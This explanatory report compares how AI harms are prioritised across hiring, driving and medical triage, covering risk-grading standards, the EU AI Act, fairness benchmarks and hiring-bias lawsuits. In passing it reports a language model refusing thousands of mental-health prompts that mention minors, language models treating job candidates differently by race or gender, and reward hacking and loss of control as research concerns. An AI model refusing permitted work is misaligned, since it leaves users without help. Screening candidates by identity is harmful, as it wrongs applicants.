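# How the stakes of a domain shape the priority given to immediate and long-run AI harms

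## Immediate harms, long-run risks and what is meant by stakes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do harm in many ways, and the people who build, buy, regulate and study them disagree about which harms deserve attention first. Their answers depend largely on where they work. A hiring manager who uses software to screen job applications will probably name discrimination, in which qualified people are rejected because of their sex, race or age. An engineer responsible for the safety of automated vehicles will name crashes. An emergency physician whose hospital uses AI to sort arriving patients by urgency will worry that the software will classify a heart attack as indigestion. A researcher at a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, may name a catastrophe, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that its developers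 can no longer control.

The manager, the engineer and the physician have named immediate harms, which AI systems already in use cause now or will cause within a few years. The researcher has named a long-run risk, which is possible large-scale harm from more capable or more widespread AI. "Long-run" is the conventional term, although some of the people most worried about such harm expect it within years. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing the ability to shape its future. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers very large-scale harm whether or not it ends in extinction, and authors differ over how large the harm must be.

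Whether a harm is immediate is a separate question from whether it has already happened. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) use "AI incident" only for events in which an AI system has led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A braking fault that has not yet hurt anyone is therefore a hazard, though the harm it could cause is immediate.

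To compare harms this different, analysts often multiply the probability of a harm by its severity to get an expected harm. Suppose one fault has a 10% chance of injuring 100 people and another has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring 10 million. Each comes to ten expected injuries. But if nobody can measure the second probability, someone else could as reasonably put it at one in ten thousand, which raises the expected injuries to 1,000. Much of the disagreement about long-run risks is over probabilities that are similarly hard to measure. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call the probability that people assign to out-of-control AI arguably one of the root differences between the opposing sides. Analysts can also combine probability and severity in other ways. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes risk as "a function of" the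 two, which leaves room to give the worst outcomes extra weight.

### What makes the stakes of a domain high

A domain is a setting in which people use an AI system, such as hiring, driving or medical triage. Its stakes depend on how bad an error can be, how many people it affects, whether it can be undone, how easy it is to notice, and who suffers the harm.

Several of these components have a longer history in human rights policy. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* defines scale as the gravity of the impact and scope as the number of people it affects or could affect. Irremediability concerns how easily those people could return to their position before the impact.

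A fatal crash is more serious than a lost job offer. But a screening product that many employers buy can repeat the same error in every applicant pool, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only the applicants they review. Death is irreversible, whereas an employer can reopen a rejected application, at least until someone else has the job.

The visibility of a harm greatly affects how much attention it gets, though it is not one of the UN's three criteria. A crash leaves wreckage and usually a police report. A rejected applicant rarely sees how the software treated anyone else, and so has little basis for suspecting discrimination. A missed emergency falls between the two. The patient may get worse in the waiting room, or may go home and later go to another hospital, in which case staff at the first may never learn of the mistake. Unnoticed errors keep recurring, and they are missing from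 the records people use to decide what to fix.

The people harmed by an AI system may not be the ones who chose to use it. A biased hiring tool can reject applicants who had no say in the employer's decision to buy it, and a self-driving car can injure pedestrians who did not choose it. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should pay special attention to people at heightened risk of vulnerability or marginalization, so the same error can call for more urgent action when it affects people with less protection.

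Under the same principles, companies that cannot address every impact at once should begin with the most severe and with those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The official commentary adds that severity is relative to the other impacts the company has identified. This partly explains the four answers. A hospital compares a missed heart attack with the other errors its triage software can make, which do not include an engineered pandemic. The rule gives less guidance for comparing domains, because a physician can argue that delay is fatal within the hour and a frontier researcher can argue that extinction allows no remedy.

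### Why "near-term" and "long-term" make a poor axis

People often sort these concerns into "near-term" and "long-term" issues. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) object that these terms combine several questions that have separate answers. They cite a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defines near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. The guide therefore defines near-term issues by date but long-term issues by the state of the technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the single axis with four dimensions, each of them a spectrum.

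| Dimension | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further into the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Uncertain, speculative problems |
| Extremity | Effects of any size | Effects that may be very large |

An issue can be near on one dimension and far on another. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithmic systems could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. A hiring tool already on the market is near on capabilities, but it is far on impacts if the people it wrongly rejects earn less for decades and their children start at a disadvantage. It may also be far on certainty, since an auditor can measure the tool's rejection rates this year but not its effect on the next generation. Prunkl and Whittlestone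 focused most of their own research on the longer-term impacts of nearer-term systems because they thought others had neglected this area.

Careless use of the two words has also led people to mistake what they disagree about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered him with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem already.

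Certainty and extremity, unlike the other two dimensions, describe motives for choosing a problem. Someone who wants firm evidence will lean towards documented harms, while someone who wants to prevent the largest losses may have to accept speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension drives much of the divide. Moral views also affect this choice, since someone who thinks the worst-off should be helped first has a reason to work on discrimination whatever the odds of catastrophe.

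Some recent assessments treat the evidence for a risk separately from its severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on more than 100 independent experts, covers both risks that are already causing documented harm and risks that are uncertain but could be severe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists evidence and severity separately for each major risk. Its severity entries range from substantial actual harm, for criminal misuse, to limited current harm that accumulates over time, which would not fit well on a single scale from immediate to long-run.

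Bristow and colleagues also note that "near term" can make people who study bias sound short-sighted, even though bias will be around for the foreseeable future. They add that "long term" flatters people who study loss of control, even though loss of control may cause serious harm within a decade.

### Two communities and the letters of 2023

The "AI safety" community began to form in the early 2000s around the idea that advanced AI might end or permanently cripple human civilisation. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They say a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this philosophical worry into a technical agenda, with problems such as harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.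 Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how web forums, career advice and prize competitions held the community together. Its members drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded a large grant programme for the community. The programme collapsed when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived.

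AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias and fairness, as well as critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers looked at systems already in use and asked who gained, who lost and who was accountable. According to Roytburg and Miller, a safety researcher tends to see a badly specified objective where an ethics researcher tends to see a social system passing on old inequities at greater scale. By 2016 the two groups were openly in dispute. The researcher Kate Crawford wrote in *The New York Times* that worry about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2016) quoted the line in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and argued that better norms, technical research and government policy could serve both sides. The two groups have nonetheless mostly published separately. Over 80%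 of the research collaborations that Roytburg and Miller counted were within a single group.

Two public statements in 2023 brought the dispute to a much larger audience. In March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its questions ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, and its first note cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper critical of large language models. Within days, the researchers behind that paper replied in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They called longtermism a dangerous ideology and wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including worker exploitation,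 data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The reply's word "none" was too strong. The letter called for watermarking of synthetic media, auditing, and liability for harm caused by AI, and the reply endorsed the watermarking. The critics were right that the letter does not mention exploited workers or stolen data. The two groups disagreed most about whether a debate about products already on sale should be framed around imagined future minds.

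The second statement was a single sentence. In May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the same release that the world also had to grapple with immediate risks such as misinformation. The statement was too short to cover those risks. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna responded in Scientific American that the real threat was wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing and health care.

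Some people and organisations are concerned about both immediate and long-run harms. According to VentureBeat, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, cited a working group whose members held that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warranted urgent attention. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch says it works on present and near-future harms and takes long-term risks seriously, but rejects human-level AI as the sole focus.

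### What "AI safety" covers

The meaning of "AI safety" is in dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Research on biased hiring software then qualifies as fully as research on runaway superintelligence. They think that many people in the field would accept this definition if asked, but often speak and act on a narrower one, the Catastrophic Conception, which confines the field mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. As evidence they cite mission statements and research overviews. One influential agenda from 2021, for example, defines safety research as work to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

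They test the definitions by asking which best explains why the field's typical projects belong together, and which would do most to reduce harm. They make a good case on the first question. Researchers who study how models withstand attack or how they work internally mostly experiment on existing systems, and their methods apply to both small and large harms. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training data contains.

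The argument about reducing harm is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare an imagined research community that ranks projects purely by the harm they can be expected to prevent with one that rules out every non-catastrophic project in advance. The unrestricted community does better almost by construction. Real funders cannot directly measure how much harm a project will prevent, especially when the system does not exist yet, and some may judge better by specialising. To the worry that a broad definition would leave work on catastrophe underfunded, Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would still come first wherever it had more merit. They suspect that it does not have more merit, but whether they are right depends on probabilities and on what research can achieve, not on how safety is defined. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could fully accept the Safety Conception and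 still spend nearly every dollar on preventing extinction.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's more modest practical proposals are shared conferences and journals, AI companies without separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders who do not require applicants to mention catastrophe. The broad definition would still not cover all of AI ethics. They exclude much of the work on whether those who wield power through AI do so legitimately, and on justice for people whom AI systems have already harmed, because the main purpose of that work is not to reduce harm.

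## How standards and laws grade the stakes of a domain

In several fields, a standard or law already grades the stakes, and the grade determines how much work a company must put into preventing a given failure. Car makers, developers of medical software and companies covered by the European Union's AI Act all work under such schemes. The schemes are based on different criteria, so a harm that gets the top grade in one may not count at all in another.

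### Vehicles

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it rate each fault together with the situation in which it occurs. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights that go out at night on a winding country road. Engineers would rate the same failure at noon as a separate event.

Engineers score each event on three scales, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, or how often the driving situation arises, runs from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A table converts the three scores into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest.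 A rating of QM (quality management), which is below A, means the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough.

Steering that locks while a car is moving at speed could cause a fatal crash (S3). People drive at speed all the time (E4), and a driver who cannot steer can do very little (C3). The fault therefore gets level D, the same level that EE World Online's *What are ASILs and how do they work?* gives for steering control. Each later row in this table changes one of the three inputs.

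| Steering fault | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks at speed on an ordinary road | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Stiffens, but most drivers could still stop safely | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Locks only in a less common driving situation | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |
| Locks where the people hurt would probably survive | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| Locks only in a very rare driving situation | S3 | E1 | C3 | A |

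In the full grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, the level corresponds to the sum of the three class numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. If each class stands for something several times worse or more frequent than the class below it, adding the numbers is roughly like multiplying the quantities, and the level is a crude measure of expected harm. That measure leaves out the chance that the steering will fail in the first place, but the level determines how strict the hardware and software safety requirements must be to keep that chance low.

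The severity scale stops at S3, so a fault that could kill one driver scores the same as a fault that could kill everyone on a coach. The process excludes any event that scores zero on any scale. A voice assistant that understands some accents worse than others injures nobody, so it scores S0 and the standard does not apply to it. A lethal fault is also excluded if the assessor rates the driving situation "incredible". This rule is sensible for designing cars, but if applied to AI in general, it would exclude any catastrophe that the assessor found too far-fetched to score.

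Controllability means control by the driver, not by the vehicle's electronics, so there is little to measure in a driverless car. An assessor would probably have to rate nearly every serious fault C3.

The scores also depend heavily on judgement. Synopsys' *What is ASIL?* notes that the definitions rely on words such as "usually" and "likely", and that "usually" avoiding injury could mean 60% of the time or 90%. Exposure to black ice also differs between Tahiti and Canada. The engineering society SAE has tried to reduce this ambiguity with worked results in *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), but these cover only collisions caused by motion-control systems in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes.

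### Medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, published a grading scheme for stand-alone medical software in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The first of its two inputs is the state of the patient. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. It is serious if treatment matters but clinicians normally have time to notice a wrong recommendation, and non-serious if the illness progresses slowly and predictably.

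The other input is how directly the software's output leads to care. Software is classed as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, and informs clinical management if its output triggers no near-term action. The two inputs combine to give a category from I, the lowest impact, to IV, the highest.

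| State of the patient | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

IMDRF counts triage as driving clinical management, so a program that ranks emergency patients with suspected heart attacks is in category III. A program that diagnosed the heart attacks would be in category IV, and one that only gathered background information for the physician would be in category II. If the triage program handled only minor, predictable complaints, it would be in category I. When a manufacturer states that its software is for several kinds of patient, the software is placed in the highest category that applies to any of them.

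The grid has only nine cells, so it sometimes gives the same category to software that few hospitals would worry about equally. Software that plays sounds to relieve tinnitus is in category III because it treats a condition that IMDRF classes as serious. Software that plans radiation treatment for a tumour is also in category III, because it aids treatment in a critical condition.

The grid also leaves out how often the software is wrong, so a triage program that misses 1% of emergencies and one that misses 10% can both be in category III. The category doesn't depend on whether the misses fall mainly on women or on older patients, although a fragile patient population counts towards a critical rating. IMDRF states that the transparency of a program's inputs, while important, does not affect its category. Developers are supposed to deal with these issues during design and testing, and IMDRF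 (2025) has since added a longer document on the risks specific to software.

The framework is voluntary and does not replace national law. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first decides whether software is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work with medical information of the kind clinicians use in caring for patients. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

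The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 2026. It treats urgency mainly as part of the fourth test. The reason is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse when they have no time to consider anything else. At a briefing for industry, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials showed how this changes the result for otherwise similar software:

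- A program that estimates a patient's general risk of future heart trouble can escape enforcement. A program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is a device.
- A program that recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain can also escape. If it does the same for acute back pain after an injury, it is a device.
- Software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device, and so is software that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre.

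The officials said that software for acute care can still pass all four tests, and that a prediction about the next 24 hours does not always fail them. The result depends on whether the clinician has time to check the software's reasoning. ISO 26262 includes the same consideration, which it calls controllability. In both schemes, a fault is more serious when the person in charge cannot catch it.

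The two medical schemes can lead to different assessments of the same product. Both use almost identical words to describe software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal. IMDRF puts the software in category II because it considers the condition not normally time-critical, while the FDA says the software supports time-critical decisions.

In other respects the FDA has become more permissive. It now declines to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the agency will decide whether only one option is appropriate. The officials also said that software built on a large language model can pass the fourth test if it gives clinicians enough information to review its recommendations. The FDA withdrew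 its separate 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

### The European Union's list of uses

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers many domains. It bans a few practices outright. Since 2 December 2026 these have included AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The next grade down is high-risk, which a system can reach in two ways.

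An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is through Annex III, a list of uses that includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, triaging emergency patients and deciding which emergency calls get a response first. Other entries cover education, credit, law enforcement and the courts. The second is through Annex I, a list of existing product safety laws, which covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Many medical devices qualify this way. Cars are in a separate part of Annex I to which most of the Act does not apply directly, so EU vehicle law remains the main control on automated driving.

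A system's grade depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends for it. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check for bias, provide for human oversight and show that they comply before they sell. The high-risk grade has no levels within it, so the same requirements apply to a recruiter's tool that screens fifty applicants a year and one that screens five million.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone that date and entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), stand-alone systems for the Annex III uses now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, has until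 2 August 2028. Hiring software clearly gets the earlier date. Triage software is harder to place because it is a listed use and may also be a medical device. On a literal reading, the earlier date applies because triage is a listed use, though a manufacturer might argue for the later one.

The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market from the duties unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A vendor that lawfully launches a screening tool in November 2027 could sell the same model to private employers for years without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Most vendors update their software regularly, so how many existing systems the duties cover will depend largely on which updates regulators consider significant.

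The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The delay did not reflect a new view that biased hiring or bad triage mattered less. But people rejected by hiring software will wait at least sixteen months longer for protection, while the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have kept their timetable.

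### Putting numbers on the difference between domains

The AI Act does not rank one high-risk use above another. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tried to build severity into a single fairness score for language models. They tested eight models on twelve datasets from nine domains and sorted the domains into tiers by three criteria: whether the harm is reversible, whether it falls on vulnerable people, and whether it is immediate or builds up over time.

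| Tier | Weight | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 | Medical decisions, legal judgment, recruitment, mental health |
| Moderate | 2 | Education, recommendations, translation |
| Mild | 1 | News summaries, general-purpose chatbots |

In most of the tests the researchers varied details of identity and checked whether the model's answer changed. For recruitment they took a résumé, added a phrase such as "Arab female", and looked for a change between accepting and rejecting the candidate. Claude 4 changed its decision in 9.1% of cases and the smallest LLaMA model in 37%. They converted the result for each dataset into a score s between 0 and 1, where higher is fairer, and combined the scores using the weight w of each dataset's tier:

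HALF = 100 × (sum of w × s) ÷ (sum of w)

Six of the twelve datasets are in the severe tier. They make up half of a plain average and two-thirds of the weighted one.

Mekky and colleagues report a larger change in the models' ranking than their scores support. Compared with a plain average of the twelve scores, weighting moves o4-mini past GPT-4.1-mini into second place and the smallest LLaMA model past the largest one tested into seventh. GPT-4.1 is fifth of the eight models on both averages. The paper instead reports that GPT-4.1 falls from second place with 60.3 to what it calls fourth with 47.5, and that Claude 4 stays first but its lead over the runner-up shrinks from 16 points to about 2. The paper's "unweighted" figures are not the averages of the twelve scores printed beside them. For all eight models they match, after rounding, the score on a single chatbot dataset called BBQ, which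 suggests a mistake in the table.

So tripling the weight of the severe domains made little difference to which model ranked first. The separate domain scores are more useful to a buyer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on film recommendations and 0.10 on a test of recognising suicide-related risk factors in social media posts. Even that gap needs careful interpretation, because the 0.10 reflects a loss of only 1.7 to 2.8 points in performance when the researchers added an age, gender or ethnicity to the posts. Some low scores came from refusals rather than biased answers. In another mental health test, one LLaMA model refused more than 6,200 prompts, often when a post mentioned a minor, and the method counted the empty replies as unfair. A hospital might still regard a tool that declines to assess teenagers as discriminating against them.

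HALF presents its tiers and weights as value judgements that users are invited to change. It puts education in the moderate tier because students meet many teachers and tests that can correct an error, whereas the EU AI Act classes several educational uses as high-risk. HALF tests the choice of learning material, while the Act covers decisions such as admission, so the difference shows how much a domain's grade depends on which use is assessed.

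### Slow harm and models without a fixed use

HALF gives less weight to harm that builds up gradually, partly because people have time to correct it. This is reasonable for a single student whose software sets exercises that are too easy, since a teacher may notice, but less so if the software holds back girls in thousands of schools by an amount too small for any one teacher to see. The vehicle and medical schemes can also underrate small harms that add up, because engineers using ISO 26262 rate one hazardous event at a time and IMDRF's categories mostly concern the care of an individual patient, with some allowance for public health. A small harm repeated often enough can therefore do more damage than a rare severe one and still not receive a high grade.

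Harm that spreads across domains is also hard to grade. Suppose a hiring tool, a lender's credit model and a landlord's screening service all mark an applicant down for an unusual employment history. Each company can assess its own product properly and find a modest error rate, even though the applicant loses a job, a loan and a flat. If all three products run on the same underlying language model, their errors are more likely to affect the same people.

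General-purpose models cause a more basic problem because all of these schemes require knowing what the system is for. An IMDRF category depends on the manufacturer's statement of intended use. Under the Digital Omnibus, a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, though a component whose failure endangers them also counts as safety-related. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant states no medical purpose, but someone with chest pain may still consult it. Mekky and colleagues put general chatbots in the mild tier because, they argue, users understand the chatbots' limitations and do not treat the answers as authoritative, which is doubtful for a frightened person. They would move a specialised medical chatbot to the severe tier, even if it used the same model and gave the same answer.

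In the HALF tests, models that were fair in one domain were often unfair in another, so the result of a single test cannot be applied everywhere. A good result on film recommendations, for example, is weak evidence that a model will be fair in a hospital. The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models do not depend on a model having a fixed use, because they place duties on its developer, with additional duties for the largest models.

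## Hiring: why discrimination comes first

An applicant rejected by an automated tool usually loses one interview and seldom has grounds to suspect bias. Even someone a tool has rejected fifty times because of their age gets the same kind of email as every other rejected applicant. The recruiter may not notice either, because the top-ranked candidates appear first and the rest are several pages down. The bias shows up only when someone compares results for hundreds or thousands of applicants.

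Employers have a strong reason to put discrimination first, because it has been illegal for decades and the injured person can sue. United States federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, religion, disability, age (from 40 upwards) and several other traits. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out that these laws already apply to automated decisions in every state. They protect applicants even if a tool screens them out before anyone reads their applications. The EU's high-risk list also covers hiring software, though its duties have yet to start.

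Legal 500 describes two ways hiring software can come to discriminate. A model trained on the records of a mostly young or male workforce may score applicants higher if they resemble those workers. A model may also rely on a proxy, such as graduation year, zip code or unbroken employment, that correlates with a protected trait nobody entered into the system.

### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

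Most disputes about hiring tools concern adverse impact, also called disparate impact, because intent is hard to prove when software does the sorting. Adverse impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice rejects a protected group at a substantially higher rate. The applicant does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* explains that under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, the employer must then show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer can still lose if another method would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect.

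Since 1978, federal agencies have used a rule of thumb to decide which differences in selection rates deserve attention. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. The agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 1,000 female applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67, which is below the threshold. The tool would have had to advance at least 240 women to meet it.

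The ratio doesn't account for sample size. An employer who advances three of ten men and two of ten women also gets 0.67, but chance could easily produce that result, so courts also consider statistical significance. Conversely, if 30% of 100,000 men and 25% of 100,000 women advance, the ratio of 0.83 passes the test, even though 5,000 fewer women than men advance.

The test can also miss bias against a combination of traits. In this invented example, a tool disfavours only Black women.

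| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| White women | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Women overall advance at 25% and men at 30%, a ratio of 0.83. The rates for Black and White applicants are also 25% and 30%, so the tool passes on both sex and race, even though Black women have a ratio of 0.67 against every other group.

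Equal selection rates don't guarantee fair treatment, because a tool can advance women at the same rate as men and still pick the less qualified women. The rates also leave out people whom the job advert discouraged from applying. Employers often don't record which group each applicant belongs to, and without that information nobody can compare the rates.

### Language models as screeners

Researchers have long measured discrimination by sending employers matching applications under different names. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that applicants in Boston and Chicago with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names (an impact ratio of 0.67). Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points. These studies are now mainly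 useful as a baseline for software.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model was told to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to giving a candidate a phone interview. A second test, with 48,048 pairs, compared men's and women's names on thirteen of the models. The table gives results for six of the models, in percentage points.

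| Model | Race gap (White minus Black) | Gender gap (male minus female) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | not significant | not significant |

The one model from 2023 favoured White and male names. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no significant racial gap, and ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave better first overcorrected the original bias and then brought it close to zero. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence for the original bias comes from a single model. They also used one prompt, gave the models the job title without a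 full description, and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newer OpenAI models.

GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. The candidate with the White name got the yes in 953 of those pairs, and the candidate with the Black name in 443. A recruiter who checked a few dozen of the model's decisions would probably have found nothing wrong. Applying the four-fifths rule might not have revealed the disparity either, because a gap of 2.12 points breaks the rule only if fewer than about 10.6% of the favoured group get callbacks.

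An average gap can also hide much arbitrary treatment. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two names different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. About 1,460 of those decisions favoured the White name and about 2,180 the Black name, so the net gap in favour of Black names was only 3.01 points. Mekky and colleagues counted every changed decision in their HALF test, so their recruitment figures were larger than these net gaps.

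Results from other experiments differ on who benefits. An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower. These differences could shift the chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. Most of those models came out in 2024, so their age does not explain the conflict with Gao and colleagues' results. Averaging might explain it, because one overall figure for race could combine a penalty for Black men with an advantage for Black women.

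The wording of the task may matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews work by David Rozado, who tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all favoured women. The paper contrasts this result with a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi, in which ChatGPT's judgements of candidates reflected the emphasis on leadership and technical skill in adverts from male-dominated fields. An employer therefore learns little from a published result unless its own tool uses the same model with similar instructions.

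Companies often answer that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment in which 528 people chose between job candidates. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured no race, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one racial group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

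### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over AI screening is partly about who really decides. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued Workday in 2023. The company sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that, by Mobley's account, companies using Workday's tools rejected him more than 100 times, sometimes within hours of his application.

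In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the adverse impact claims continue, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if the employers had handed part of their screening to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed a collective age discrimination claim, open to people aged 40 or over who had applied through the platform since September 2020. More than 15,000 people joined.

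In June 2026, Judge Lin let most of an expanded complaint against Workday proceed. Applicants from other states can now sue under California law because they allege that Workday designed and ran its hiring tools from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. In September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

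Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and also asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000.

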